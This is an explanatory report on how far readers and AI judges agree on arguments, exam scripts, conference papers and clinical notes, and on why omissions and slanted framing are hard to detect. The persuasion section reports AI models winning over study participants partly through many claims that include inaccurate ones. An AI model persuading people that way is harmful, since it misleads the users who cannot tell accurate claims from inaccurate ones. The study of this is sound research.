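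The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. People rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. The researchers chose some of these because their best judge models disagreed about them.

Hume is usually credited with the claim that nobody can derive a statement about what ought to be from statements about what is. One argument against it uses characters from P. G. Wodehouse. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The argument is valid, and both premises look like statements of fact. Given suitable definitions, the proof checker Lean would quickly accept it.

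One critique is that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise is only about what she believes, and a person can report a moral belief without sharing it. Another critique is of the premise that all her beliefs are true. For the argument to work, this premise has to imply that whenever Aunt Dahlia thinks people ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim. The table gives the range of scores from three raters.

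| Dimension | What it measures | "Her belief contains an ought" | "Trusting all her beliefs is a moral claim" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on what the critique attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes what it attacks | 0 to 0.10 | 1 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0 to 0.20 | 1 |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1 | 0.90 to 1 |
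| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0 to 0.05 | 0.95 to 1 |

Both critiques are short and clear, and both attack something the argument needs. They differ only in strength, correctness and overall score, and scoring those requires understanding the difference between describing a belief and endorsing it. In one of its largest errors on the dataset, Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9 for strength, 1.0 for correctness and 0.9 overall. It identified the premise as describing a belief but still treated it as covertly making a moral claim.

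Rating a critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes when both the critique and the position are short. At ten minutes each, rating all 951 critiques once would take about 160 hours. Judging a critique of a few sentences may well take as long as writing it, and the judgement covers only one objection to one position.

### Agreement between the raters

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so the dataset mostly reflects one person's judgement. To find out how far others shared it, four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. The raters then discussed their scores in writing and in two meetings totalling seven or eight hours. They were told to change a score only because of a point about the argument, never just because others disagreed.

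Before discussion, the raters' scores differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, depending on the rater. Afterwards, they differed by 0.06 to 0.07. Each score is a weighted average of the separate dimensions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of the large early disagreements arose because raters had interpreted a position or critique differently, a problem that also arises when translating arguments into logic. In one case, raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion came to agree closely on its strength, as the project's thesis would predict.

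Three large disagreements remained. The first was over a critique of the position that poverty does not make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique rejects this on the grounds that it is odd to call a person whose government removes their legs at birth unfree to walk, but not a person born without legs. The raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending partly on how compelling they found the comparison. The second was over a critique that used people's right to choose where they live to object to a proposal to relocate households so that every district has the country's ethnic mix. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters could not agree on whether the proposal had already taken this obvious point into account. The third was a difference of interpretation, and each side still found the other's reading implausible.

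Raters also struggled to decide how much outside knowledge to use for some other items in the dataset. One position compares selecting a deaf embryo with deafening a newborn baby. The critique relies on the view that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for somebody, and on the fact that the deaf child would not otherwise have existed. It looks strong by itself but weaker to a reader who knows the standard objections to that view. This is another case of defeasible reasoning, and the rubric has no exact rule for handling it.

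The results are fairly good evidence that careful people can agree about many arguments whose conclusions they dispute. But the raters were a small group of collaborators, and the closest agreement came after hours of discussion. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results.

### Judge models on the same arguments

The researchers also tested more than 40 language models as judges, all from 2025 or earlier. For each pair of critiques of the same position, they checked whether a model ranked the two in the same order as Cooper. If it didn't, the error was the gap between Cooper's two scores, so mistakes on pairs with close scores mattered little. GPT-5 did best, with an average error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Newer and larger models generally did better.

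People still agreed with each other more closely than with the models. On 209 critiques that Oesterheld also rated, his scores differed from Cooper's first scores by 0.139 on the combined measure, while GPT-5's differed from Cooper's by 0.208. Style may also have helped the models. Model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, and the researchers' long ones were almost always strong, so a judge could do fairly well by recognising who had written each critique.

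Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, barely helped. The researchers compared ten pairs of models with and without it. Error was lower with it in six pairs, higher in three and the same in one, and most of the differences were well within the uncertainty. For example, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The standard prompt already told every model to think step by step, so the comparison measured only the effect of the additional reasoning.

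Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to verify, and that the skill does not carry over well to philosophy. That would fit Wei's law that AI improves fastest on verifiable tasks. However, the experiment did not test this explanation.

Models have improved since. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model's score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score only about 85. The best models were still well below that in August, but Cooper and colleagues loosely expected them to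 approach it in about a year. A judge that reached 85 would match these experts about as well as the noise allows, including on any mistakes they share.

Another part of the index tests whether a model's answers are consistent, which requires no expert ratings. For example, a model should never give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Like validity, consistency is easy to check but doesn't show that the beliefs are true.

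### What proof checkers leave out in mathematics

Even in mathematics, where the axioms are not in dispute, Lean checks only part of what mathematicians value. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after 88 hours of work by thousands of AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Three days later Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the understanding that mathematicians really want.

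The medallists argued that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would then study and simplify those ideas through years of talks and discussion, until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI companies often rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or properly citing earlier work. The medallists warned that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could damage the field. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, traces a similar view to William Thurston, a 1982 Fields medallist, who preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems.

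In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed with the medallists. He accepted that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that ideas of what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, have always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, already fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs together, as they do with this one, and does not think this is necessarily a fault.

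Both sides therefore want something that Lean does not measure. If a proof that introduces a powerful new method and a proof that nobody can follow are both correct, Lean accepts both. To tell them apart, mathematicians have to read them, try to explain them and see whether the ideas help with other problems.

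## How reliable is a skilled reader's verdict?

The people who rated philosophical critiques came to agree closely, but they were a few collaborators who had discussed their scores for hours. Examiners and journal reviewers usually judge alone, with many other texts to read. Several large studies have measured how often two of them give the same text the same verdict.

### Exam marking in England

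More than a million students a year take England's national school exams, mainly GCSEs at 16 and A levels at 18. Exam boards monitor their examiners with *seed items*, which are answers that senior examiners have already marked. Seed items typically make up about 5% of the answers an examiner marks, and the examiner cannot tell which they are. An examiner whose marks differ too much from the senior examiners' "definitive" marks may get guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking.

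*Marking consistency metrics*, a 2018 study by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira for the exams regulator Ofqual, analysed 16.4 million marking events, nearly all from seed items. It used the gaps between examiners' marks and definitive marks to estimate the probability that a candidate receives the definitive grade, which is the grade the definitive marks would give.

Suppose that each grade covers 10 marks and that examiners' totals are normally distributed around the definitive total, with a standard deviation of 4 marks. A candidate in the middle of a grade has a 79% chance of receiving it, and a candidate on a boundary has about a 50% chance. Rhead and colleagues averaged such probabilities over the marks candidates actually got. The result depends on both how wide the grades are and how much examiners differ.

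The probability of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 in a mathematics qualification to 0.52 in an English language and literature qualification. The same report gives two reasons not to read 0.52 as a 48% failure rate. Candidates in every qualification had a probability above 0.95 of receiving the definitive grade or one next to it, and more than one mark can be justified for the same answer.

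Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* lists four sources of disagreement between examiners. Two are errors, either failing to follow the procedure or losing concentration. The other two can leave an answer with more than one legitimate mark. Examiners may be unsure what the answer reveals about the student's knowledge, which is more common in biology, or unsure what the question is meant to assess, which is more likely in English language.

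This is a fair defence of the examiners, but it doesn't make the grades more dependable. If an essay could legitimately receive marks on either side of a boundary, the student's grade depends on who marks it. The exam boards also record only one mark as definitive, so nobody can work out how much of the disagreement is error. That mark is also a judgement, made by one or more senior examiners, and Rhead and colleagues accept that it may be wrong where most examiners prefer another.

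In a companion study, *Marking consistency studies*, Holmes, Morin and colleagues took 23 exam papers and, for each one, had up to eight examiners mark the same 100 scripts. The marks varied a little more than the seed items had suggested. The published figures exclude examiners whose work the principal examiner rated as problematic, which removed 14 of the 59 recruited for English literature papers and none of the 24 recruited for mathematics.

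Some examiners are stricter than others. Paired comparison avoids this problem by asking judges only which of two answers is better, then combining many such choices statistically into a ranking. Ofqual compared this method with ordinary marking and with a third method, in which judges put several answers in order. All three produced very similar rankings. This suggests that mark schemes do not distort the order much, although all three methods rely on human judgement and could share its faults.

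### Grading without a mark scheme

Examiners in England have mark schemes, training and supervision. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, studied grading without such controls. They asked 53 distinguished readers to grade 300 papers by first-year college students on a nine-point scale. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives.

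Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven different grades out of a possible nine, and none received fewer than five. This spread overstates the disagreement, because a few eccentric readers among the 53 are enough to scatter a paper's grades across the scale. The correlation between two readers' grades is more informative. Its median across pairs of readers was 0.31, where 1 would mean that the two readers' grades rose and fell together perfectly and 0 would mean no such relationship.

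More than half of the variation in grades was random or due to individual readers' preferences. The rest included substantial agreement about which papers were good, and systematic differences that the researchers traced to five "schools of thought". The schools did not simply follow professions, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

### Two committees for the same papers

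The readers in that study came from many professions, and the students' ability varied widely. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, specialists judge other specialists' work. In 2014 its organisers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees, which did not see each other's reviews. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) re-examines the results. The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes it.

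| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers sent to both committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random choices | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49% | 51% |

The committees did better than chance, but about half the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated its review. The overall disagreement rate is lower because most papers are rejected, and two committees can easily agree to reject a weak one. In 2021, both committees accepted 99 papers and disagreed on 203. The rate is also lower because 118 of the 882 papers count as agreements, though their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the disagreement rate is 26.6%.

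The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

Some split decisions were not real disputes. The organisers asked the senior reviewers responsible for these papers what had happened, and in 48% of the answers the reviewer said the paper was borderline. In 45% the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in 7% the reviewer thought the other committee was right. But in some cases one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

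Two recent studies estimate the same kind of disagreement from ordinary reviews, without sending papers to a second committee. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated pairs of committees for another machine-learning conference, ICLR. Its simulation for 2021, with three reviewers per committee, matched the 23.0% disagreement rate that NeurIPS had observed. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that independent reviewers agreed 61.0% of the time on which of two papers was better, compared with 50% by chance.

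### The number of readers needed

Averaging several readers' scores reduces the influence of any one reader's quirks. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of such an average, meaning how well it should correlate with the average from another panel of the same size. If single readers' scores correlate at r, the reliability of an average of n readers is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

In the formula, each score is the sum of a part that all readers share and a part specific to one reader. When r is 0.5, the two parts have equal variance. Averaging nine readers' scores leaves the shared part unchanged and cuts the variance of the other part to a ninth. The reliability of the average is the shared part's fraction of the total variance, which is 1 / (1 + 1/9), or 0.9.

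| Correlation between single readers | Readers needed for 0.8 | For 0.9 | For 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 9 | 20 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The first row uses the median from Diederich and colleagues, and conference reviewers seem to agree about as much. In 2021, the two NeurIPS committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before any discussion. Nearly every paper had at least three reviewers on each committee, so by the formula, single reviewers' scores correlate at about 0.31 or less. If scores follow a bell curve, agreeing on the better of two papers 61% of the time corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34.

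Cortes and Lawrence give a higher estimate for 2014. After correcting for differences in reviewers' strictness, they attribute about half of the variation in a reviewer's scores to opinion that other reviewers did not share, which corresponds to the 0.5 row. At that level, the average scores from two groups of three reviewers should correlate at 0.75, but the real committees' averages correlated at only 0.55.

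Nine readers taking 12 minutes each would spend nearly two hours on the essay about the high street. That may be reasonable if somebody spent a week writing it, but a thousand such essays would take 1,800 hours.

Adding readers helps only if their quirks are independent. A panel from just one of the five schools of thought would agree more than a mixed panel, but its average verdict would still reflect that school's preferences, however many readers joined.

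### Agreement without accuracy

Disagreement between judges sets a minimum for their errors but no maximum. If every NeurIPS paper had a right verdict, then one of the two committees was wrong about each of the 203 papers they disagreed on in 2021, so their average error rate was at least 11.5%. It could have been much higher, because both could also have been wrong about papers they agreed on. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that choose papers by counting their references. These committees would always agree, but their decisions would not be correct.

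*APRES* (2026) found that review committees of language models can agree with one another significantly more than human committees do. This might mean that the models are better at recognising good papers, or only that they have similar biases.

Cortes and Lawrence used citations seven years later as an outside measure of each 2014 paper's quality. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. They also traced 680 rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere. Among these, papers with higher scores did tend to have more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

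That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Citations measure influence, which also depends on fashion and the author's fame. The accepted papers had also scored fairly well across the board, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation harder to detect.

### Papers with planted errors

Researchers can test reviewers by putting known errors into a paper and counting how many the reviewers report. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses, and nobody found more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference.

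Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each reviewer received three papers, each containing nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some received training after the first paper, face to face or from a self-taught package, but it had only a small effect. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and also concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

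The flaw that reviewers found most often was in how the study had assigned patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. A favourable review was therefore weak evidence that even this flaw was absent.

Adding reviewers helps less when they report the same errors, as they often do. If each of three reviewers had an independent 29% chance of finding each error, the average for the first *BMJ* paper, together they would find about 64%. In practice they would find fewer, because some errors are obvious to many reviewers and others to hardly any.

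AI systems now do much better on tests of this kind, though their results vary widely. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports detection rates on machine-learning papers ranging from 1.7% to 81.1%. The highest rate came from GPT-5.5 with a structured reviewing procedure, and it fell to 61.3% on astrophysics papers.

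These percentages can't be compared directly with the human ones because the papers and errors were different. Litvak also did not count false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence would be credited with finding every inserted mistake.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Being convinced by an argument, which readers often take as a sign that it is right, is weak evidence if wrong arguments convince them almost as often as right ones. Suppose that right and wrong arguments are equally common, and that a reader is convinced by 50% of the right ones and 45% of the wrong ones. An argument that convinces this reader has only a 53% chance of being right.

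In the main experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI models raised it by about 14 points.

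The AI models wrote far more than the debaters, and much faster. When the researchers limited a model to human message length and speed, its advantage over the debaters they had coached disappeared. The limit also cut the model's factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of *accurate* claims.

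The gap between those two percentages is weak evidence by itself because there were only 13 groups, but the participants' ratings support the same conclusion. After each conversation, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

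The experiment did not test whether people were persuaded of false conclusions, since a policy proposal has no agreed correct answer. The participants were members of the public in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, so specialists with time to investigate would presumably do better. But at five minutes a claim, looking up all 37 claims from one conversation would take about three hours.

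## Why are omissions and slanted framing hard to catch?

An *omission* is something left out of a text that would change a reader's conclusion if it were included. *Framing* is a writer's choice of emphasis, comparison and wording when presenting true statements. Either can mislead a reader even when every sentence is true, so someone who looked up every claim from a persuasive conversation would learn which were false, but not what the speaker had left out.

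### Presence and absence

A critic can point to a false sentence. If the essay about the high street says that trade rose in nine of ten similar towns, and the true number is eight, the critic can quote the sentence next to the survey and anyone can confirm the mistake. Showing that the essay contains no false sentences takes longer, but every sentence to check is on the page.

A critic who finds an omission can prove it. If the essay never mentions that most shoppers drive in from villages without buses, a quick search of the text will confirm that. But the critic had to learn about the villages from another source. To show that nothing important is missing, the critic would have to survey everything the essay could have said, and no list of that exists.

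The critic must also judge how much each missing item matters, which can depend on other missing items. The fact about the villages is a reason not to close the street, but a much weaker one if the council is about to open a car park around the corner. An essay that leaves out both facts may still lead its readers to the right conclusion, and adding only the first would make it more misleading even though it would be more complete.

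The same difference appears in answer keys, which list the acceptable answers to a question. A reviewer can see a wrong answer on the list and challenge it, but has to think of a missing answer to notice it, which is the same work as writing the key. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) planted both kinds of error in answer keys and found that language models detected the wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as the missing ones.

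Omissions are easier to find in a *closed* case, where a source document contains everything the text could include. For example, a simple program can find the lines missing from a copy of a poem. It can also find what the minutes of a recorded meeting leave out, but somebody has to decide which of those omissions are faults, because minutes should contain only what matters. The essay is an *open* case, because no document contains everything relevant to closing the street.

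### Missing lines in poems and code

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested 14 language models on the simplest case, in which the complete original is available for comparison. They removed about a tenth of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer programs, then gave each model both versions and asked it to list what was missing. The score, called F1, is 100 if a model lists every missing item and nothing else. A short program could do this task perfectly, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71.2.

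For comparison, the researchers inserted lines about Harry Potter characters instead, and asked three of the models to find those.

| Lines to find | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from poems | 73.5 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Inserted into poems | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Missing from code | 35.7 | 31.3 | 29.0 |
| Inserted into code | 97.1 | 92.1 | 86.2 |

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. A line about Harry Potter stands out in an old poem even to someone who has never seen the original, whereas finding a missing line requires comparing the two versions.

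Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism these models use to draw information from relevant positions in a text. A deleted line leaves no position to draw on. When the researchers wrote "missing line" at each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on code rose from 35.7 to 64.9, and its average over all three tasks rose from 66.9 to 83.3. This fits the explanation, but the markers also showed where lines were missing and how many, which would help any reader.

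Newer models do much better on parts of this test. The benchmark's website, *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, ranks only the original 14 models, but *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper about a standard format for describing such tests, reran it with Claude Sonnet 4. That model scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences. On code it scored only 44.7 with the original instructions, because it found 99.9% of the missing lines but listed 13 lines per document when fewer than four were missing. With more general instructions, its code score fell to 23.4. The model's answers broke down in a first run, so the researchers obtained the high scores by repeating the test in smaller batches and checking that each batch was complete.

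Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, so current models may have improved further. But as Fu and colleagues point out, even a perfect score would not show that a model can notice missing evidence or a missing step in an argument. Their test gives the model the original and counts every difference as an omission.

### Facts removed from clinical notes

AI scribes listen to medical consultations and draft the doctor's notes. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Developers commonly have a judge model read the transcript and the note and report any problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges notice omissions. The transcript contains everything the note could include, but a good note leaves much of it out.

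The researchers needed notes with known gaps. Public collections pair transcripts with notes written by clinicians, but when the researchers audited 98 of these notes, every one differed from its transcript in some way that mattered. So they had language models list the facts in each transcript and repair the note to match. Then they removed, added or altered one fact in each note, and had models from two families check most of the new removals. This produced 500 pairs of notes, 298 with an omission and 202 with a false statement. The consultations were all acted or invented.

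Even removing a fact was difficult, because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in a note. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the check. The researchers therefore also included notes in which a fragment or full restatement of the fact remained elsewhere.

The study tested eight designs for a judge, all using the same model. They differed in whether the judge had to check only accuracy or also completeness, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten, and whether it answered once or eight times. The main measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below the intact version, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 for false statements but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

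In real use there is no intact version to compare with, so a judge must decide whether to flag a note on its own. The two judge designs that used yes-or-no questions about completeness flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of intact notes. The designs that used scores flagged few notes of either kind. Neither rewording the instructions nor using a program to search for better ones produced a usable judge.

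Gemini 3.1 Pro, a judge from another model family, did better. In one design it flagged 20% of notes with an omission and only 2% of intact ones. It was still worse at detecting omissions than false statements, scoring 0.68 and 0.96 respectively. In Litvak's test of AI reviewers, the seven planted errors that every system missed were also all deletions.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but only roughly a quarter to a third of each. The task and the texts were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that omissions are not always harder to notice in practice, even though proving that there are none is harder in principle. A physician probably knows what a message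 about a new prescription should contain and checks for it.

### Checking one fact at a time

Detection improved when Fox and colleagues stopped asking "Is anything missing?" Their new method has four steps:

1. A model lists the medically relevant facts in the transcript, about 39 on average, without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades how serious it would be to leave out each remaining fact.
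3. A judge model decides for each fact whether the note contains it.
4. A program flags the note if any fact graded "critical" is absent.

This replaces a question about what is missing with a series of questions about whether a particular thing is present. A version that uses less compute puts similar instructions into a single prompt and gives the judge room to reason. An automatic search had produced that prompt earlier, but it worked poorly without the extra room to reason.

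| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Intact notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the scored designs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best of the yes-or-no designs | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Four-step method | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists facts, then checks them | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The researchers examined where the improvement came from on a smaller set of notes. An ordinary judge rated the note with the omission below the intact one 57% of the time, counting ties as half. Giving the judge the list of facts raised this to 63%, and giving it more room to reason without the list raised it to 67%. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 79%.

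Omissions are also harder to catch when a program averages its verdicts, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. Intact notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. A cut-off on this percentage that flagged 2.1% of intact notes caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate. A rubric that adds up points can hide a serious omission in the same way.

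One objection is that the method resembles the way the researchers built the test, since both begin by listing the facts in a transcript. The researchers reply that a separately written fact-checking procedure told the two notes apart about as well. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the new method and an ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and sided with the new method every time. This is useful evidence, although the physician was one of the paper's authors.

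Both new methods still miss most omissions. When the removed fact was still fully stated elsewhere in the note, the four-step method caught none of 57 cases and the single prompt caught four. These may be the least harmful omissions, although a hurried doctor may look only under the heading where the fact belongs. Listing facts also does little to expose inventions, because a note can contain an invented symptom and still include every real fact. Developers who use the four-step method would need another check for false statements.

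The published rates also did not hold for real notes from commercial scribes. The four-step method flagged 52% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22% of those in which an earlier audit had found nothing wrong. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Real notes leave out more facts, so a method that looks for missing facts finds them almost everywhere. With a stricter cut-off, the single prompt flagged 32% and 5%.

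### True statements that mislead

Suppose that 2 in 10,000 people have a certain kind of stroke each year, and that a drug reduces this to 1 in 10,000. All of these statements are then true:

- The drug halves the risk of a stroke.
- The drug spares one person in 10,000 each year.
- Without the drug, 99.98% of people avoid a stroke in a given year, and with it 99.99% do.
- In a country of 50 million people, the drug could prevent 5,000 strokes a year.

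The first and last make the drug sound important and the other two make it sound almost pointless, but a fact-checker would have to pass all four.

"Halves the risk" can mislead because it leaves out the starting risk. Halving a risk of 2 in 10,000 spares one person in 10,000, while halving a risk of 2,000 in 10,000 spares a thousand. "Spares one person in 10,000" also leaves out the starting risk, since it would describe a drop from 5,000 in 10,000 to 4,999 too. A reader who has both statements can divide 1 in 10,000 by one half to get the starting risk, 2 in 10,000. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), on detecting misinformation, describes this kind of omission, in which a writer withholds comparative figures to make a statistic seem more or less important than it is.

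A simple rule, "Give the risk with and without the drug", would catch this case, but the writer would still have to choose which period to use. Over 30 years, the same drug would cut the risk from about 60 in 10,000 to about 30, which sounds more worthwhile than a reduction from 2 to 1. The writer would also have to decide whether the headline should be about strokes prevented or about the thousands of people who take the drug without benefit.

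Framing can also sway readers when nothing is missing. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and another of 155 read them described as deaths.

| Wording | Certain outcome | Gamble | Chose certainty | Chose the gamble |
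|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance that 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people are saved, 400 die, so both groups had the same options. Critics argue that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the options different. On the usual reading, though, the wording alone reversed the majority's choice. A checker could confirm with simple arithmetic that the two descriptions match, but this would not show which one is slanted. No neutral version can serve as ground truth, because any description has to mention the saved, the dead, or both in some order.

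People also deliberately mislead others with true statements. Todd Rogers and colleagues, in *Artful Paltering* (2017), called this *paltering* and studied it in two pilot studies and six experiments, mostly about negotiation. For example, when a buyer asks about next year's sales, a company owner who expects no growth might answer, truthfully, that sales have grown steadily for the past ten years. Negotiators who paltered tended to get better terms than honest ones, but they were more likely to end up without a deal and to damage their reputations.

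People who paltered tended to stress that their statements were true, while their targets stressed the false impression. Checking each sentence can only confirm that the statements were true. To assess the impression, a checker must know what readers will conclude and what the facts are. Researchers who invent a negotiation already know the facts, but someone checking an essay about a real town would have to find them out.

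### Limits of a completeness checklist

The method that helped with clinical notes might also help with essays, but someone would have to write the checklist because there is no source document to supply it. A council, for example, could require every policy paper to state the cost, who would lose out, the main alternative and the strongest objection. Readers could then look for each item. This should catch common omissions, and a writer with no figure for the cost would have to admit it.

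But whoever writes the checklist has to know what belongs on it. A general checklist will not mention villages without buses. A checklist for this essay could, but only if its writer had studied the town, which may take as long as writing the essay. If the checklist's writer also overlooks the villages, an essay that ignores them will pass.

Language models can write checklists quickly, but they often leave things out. Chen and colleagues gave models a list of words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". Without extended reasoning, the models were better at judging one word at a time than at listing all the words that fit. Reasoning almost closed this gap for GPT-5.1, presumably because the model could apply the rule to each word in turn. Its score for the lists rose from 0.67 to 0.98 out of 1. But reasoning did not help GPT-5.1 write test suites for programs, which required working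 out from a description what each program should do, and it only partly helped Claude Opus 4.8. A checklist for an essay about closing a street is more like a test suite, because no rule generates everything relevant to the closure.

Whoever writes the list must also decide how much each item matters. When Fox and colleagues asked two models to grade the seriousness of clinical details without a rubric, the models' agreement was only 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different pair of models, given a written rubric, reached 0.66. The strictness of the standard mattered even more in a related audit of real notes, where the share with something worth reporting ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%. *IatroBench* (2026) separates dangerous omissions in medical answers from trivial ones by grading them from 0 to 4 on the harm they could do, but each grade is still a judgement.

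An item can also be present but inadequate. *Beyond Omission* (2026) compared three models' answers in English and Bengali against lists of required information. Counts of missing critical items showed no difference between the languages, but broader measures of coverage and success showed that two of the models did worse in Bengali. Similarly, an essay can satisfy the requirement "State the strongest objection" with one dismissive sentence.

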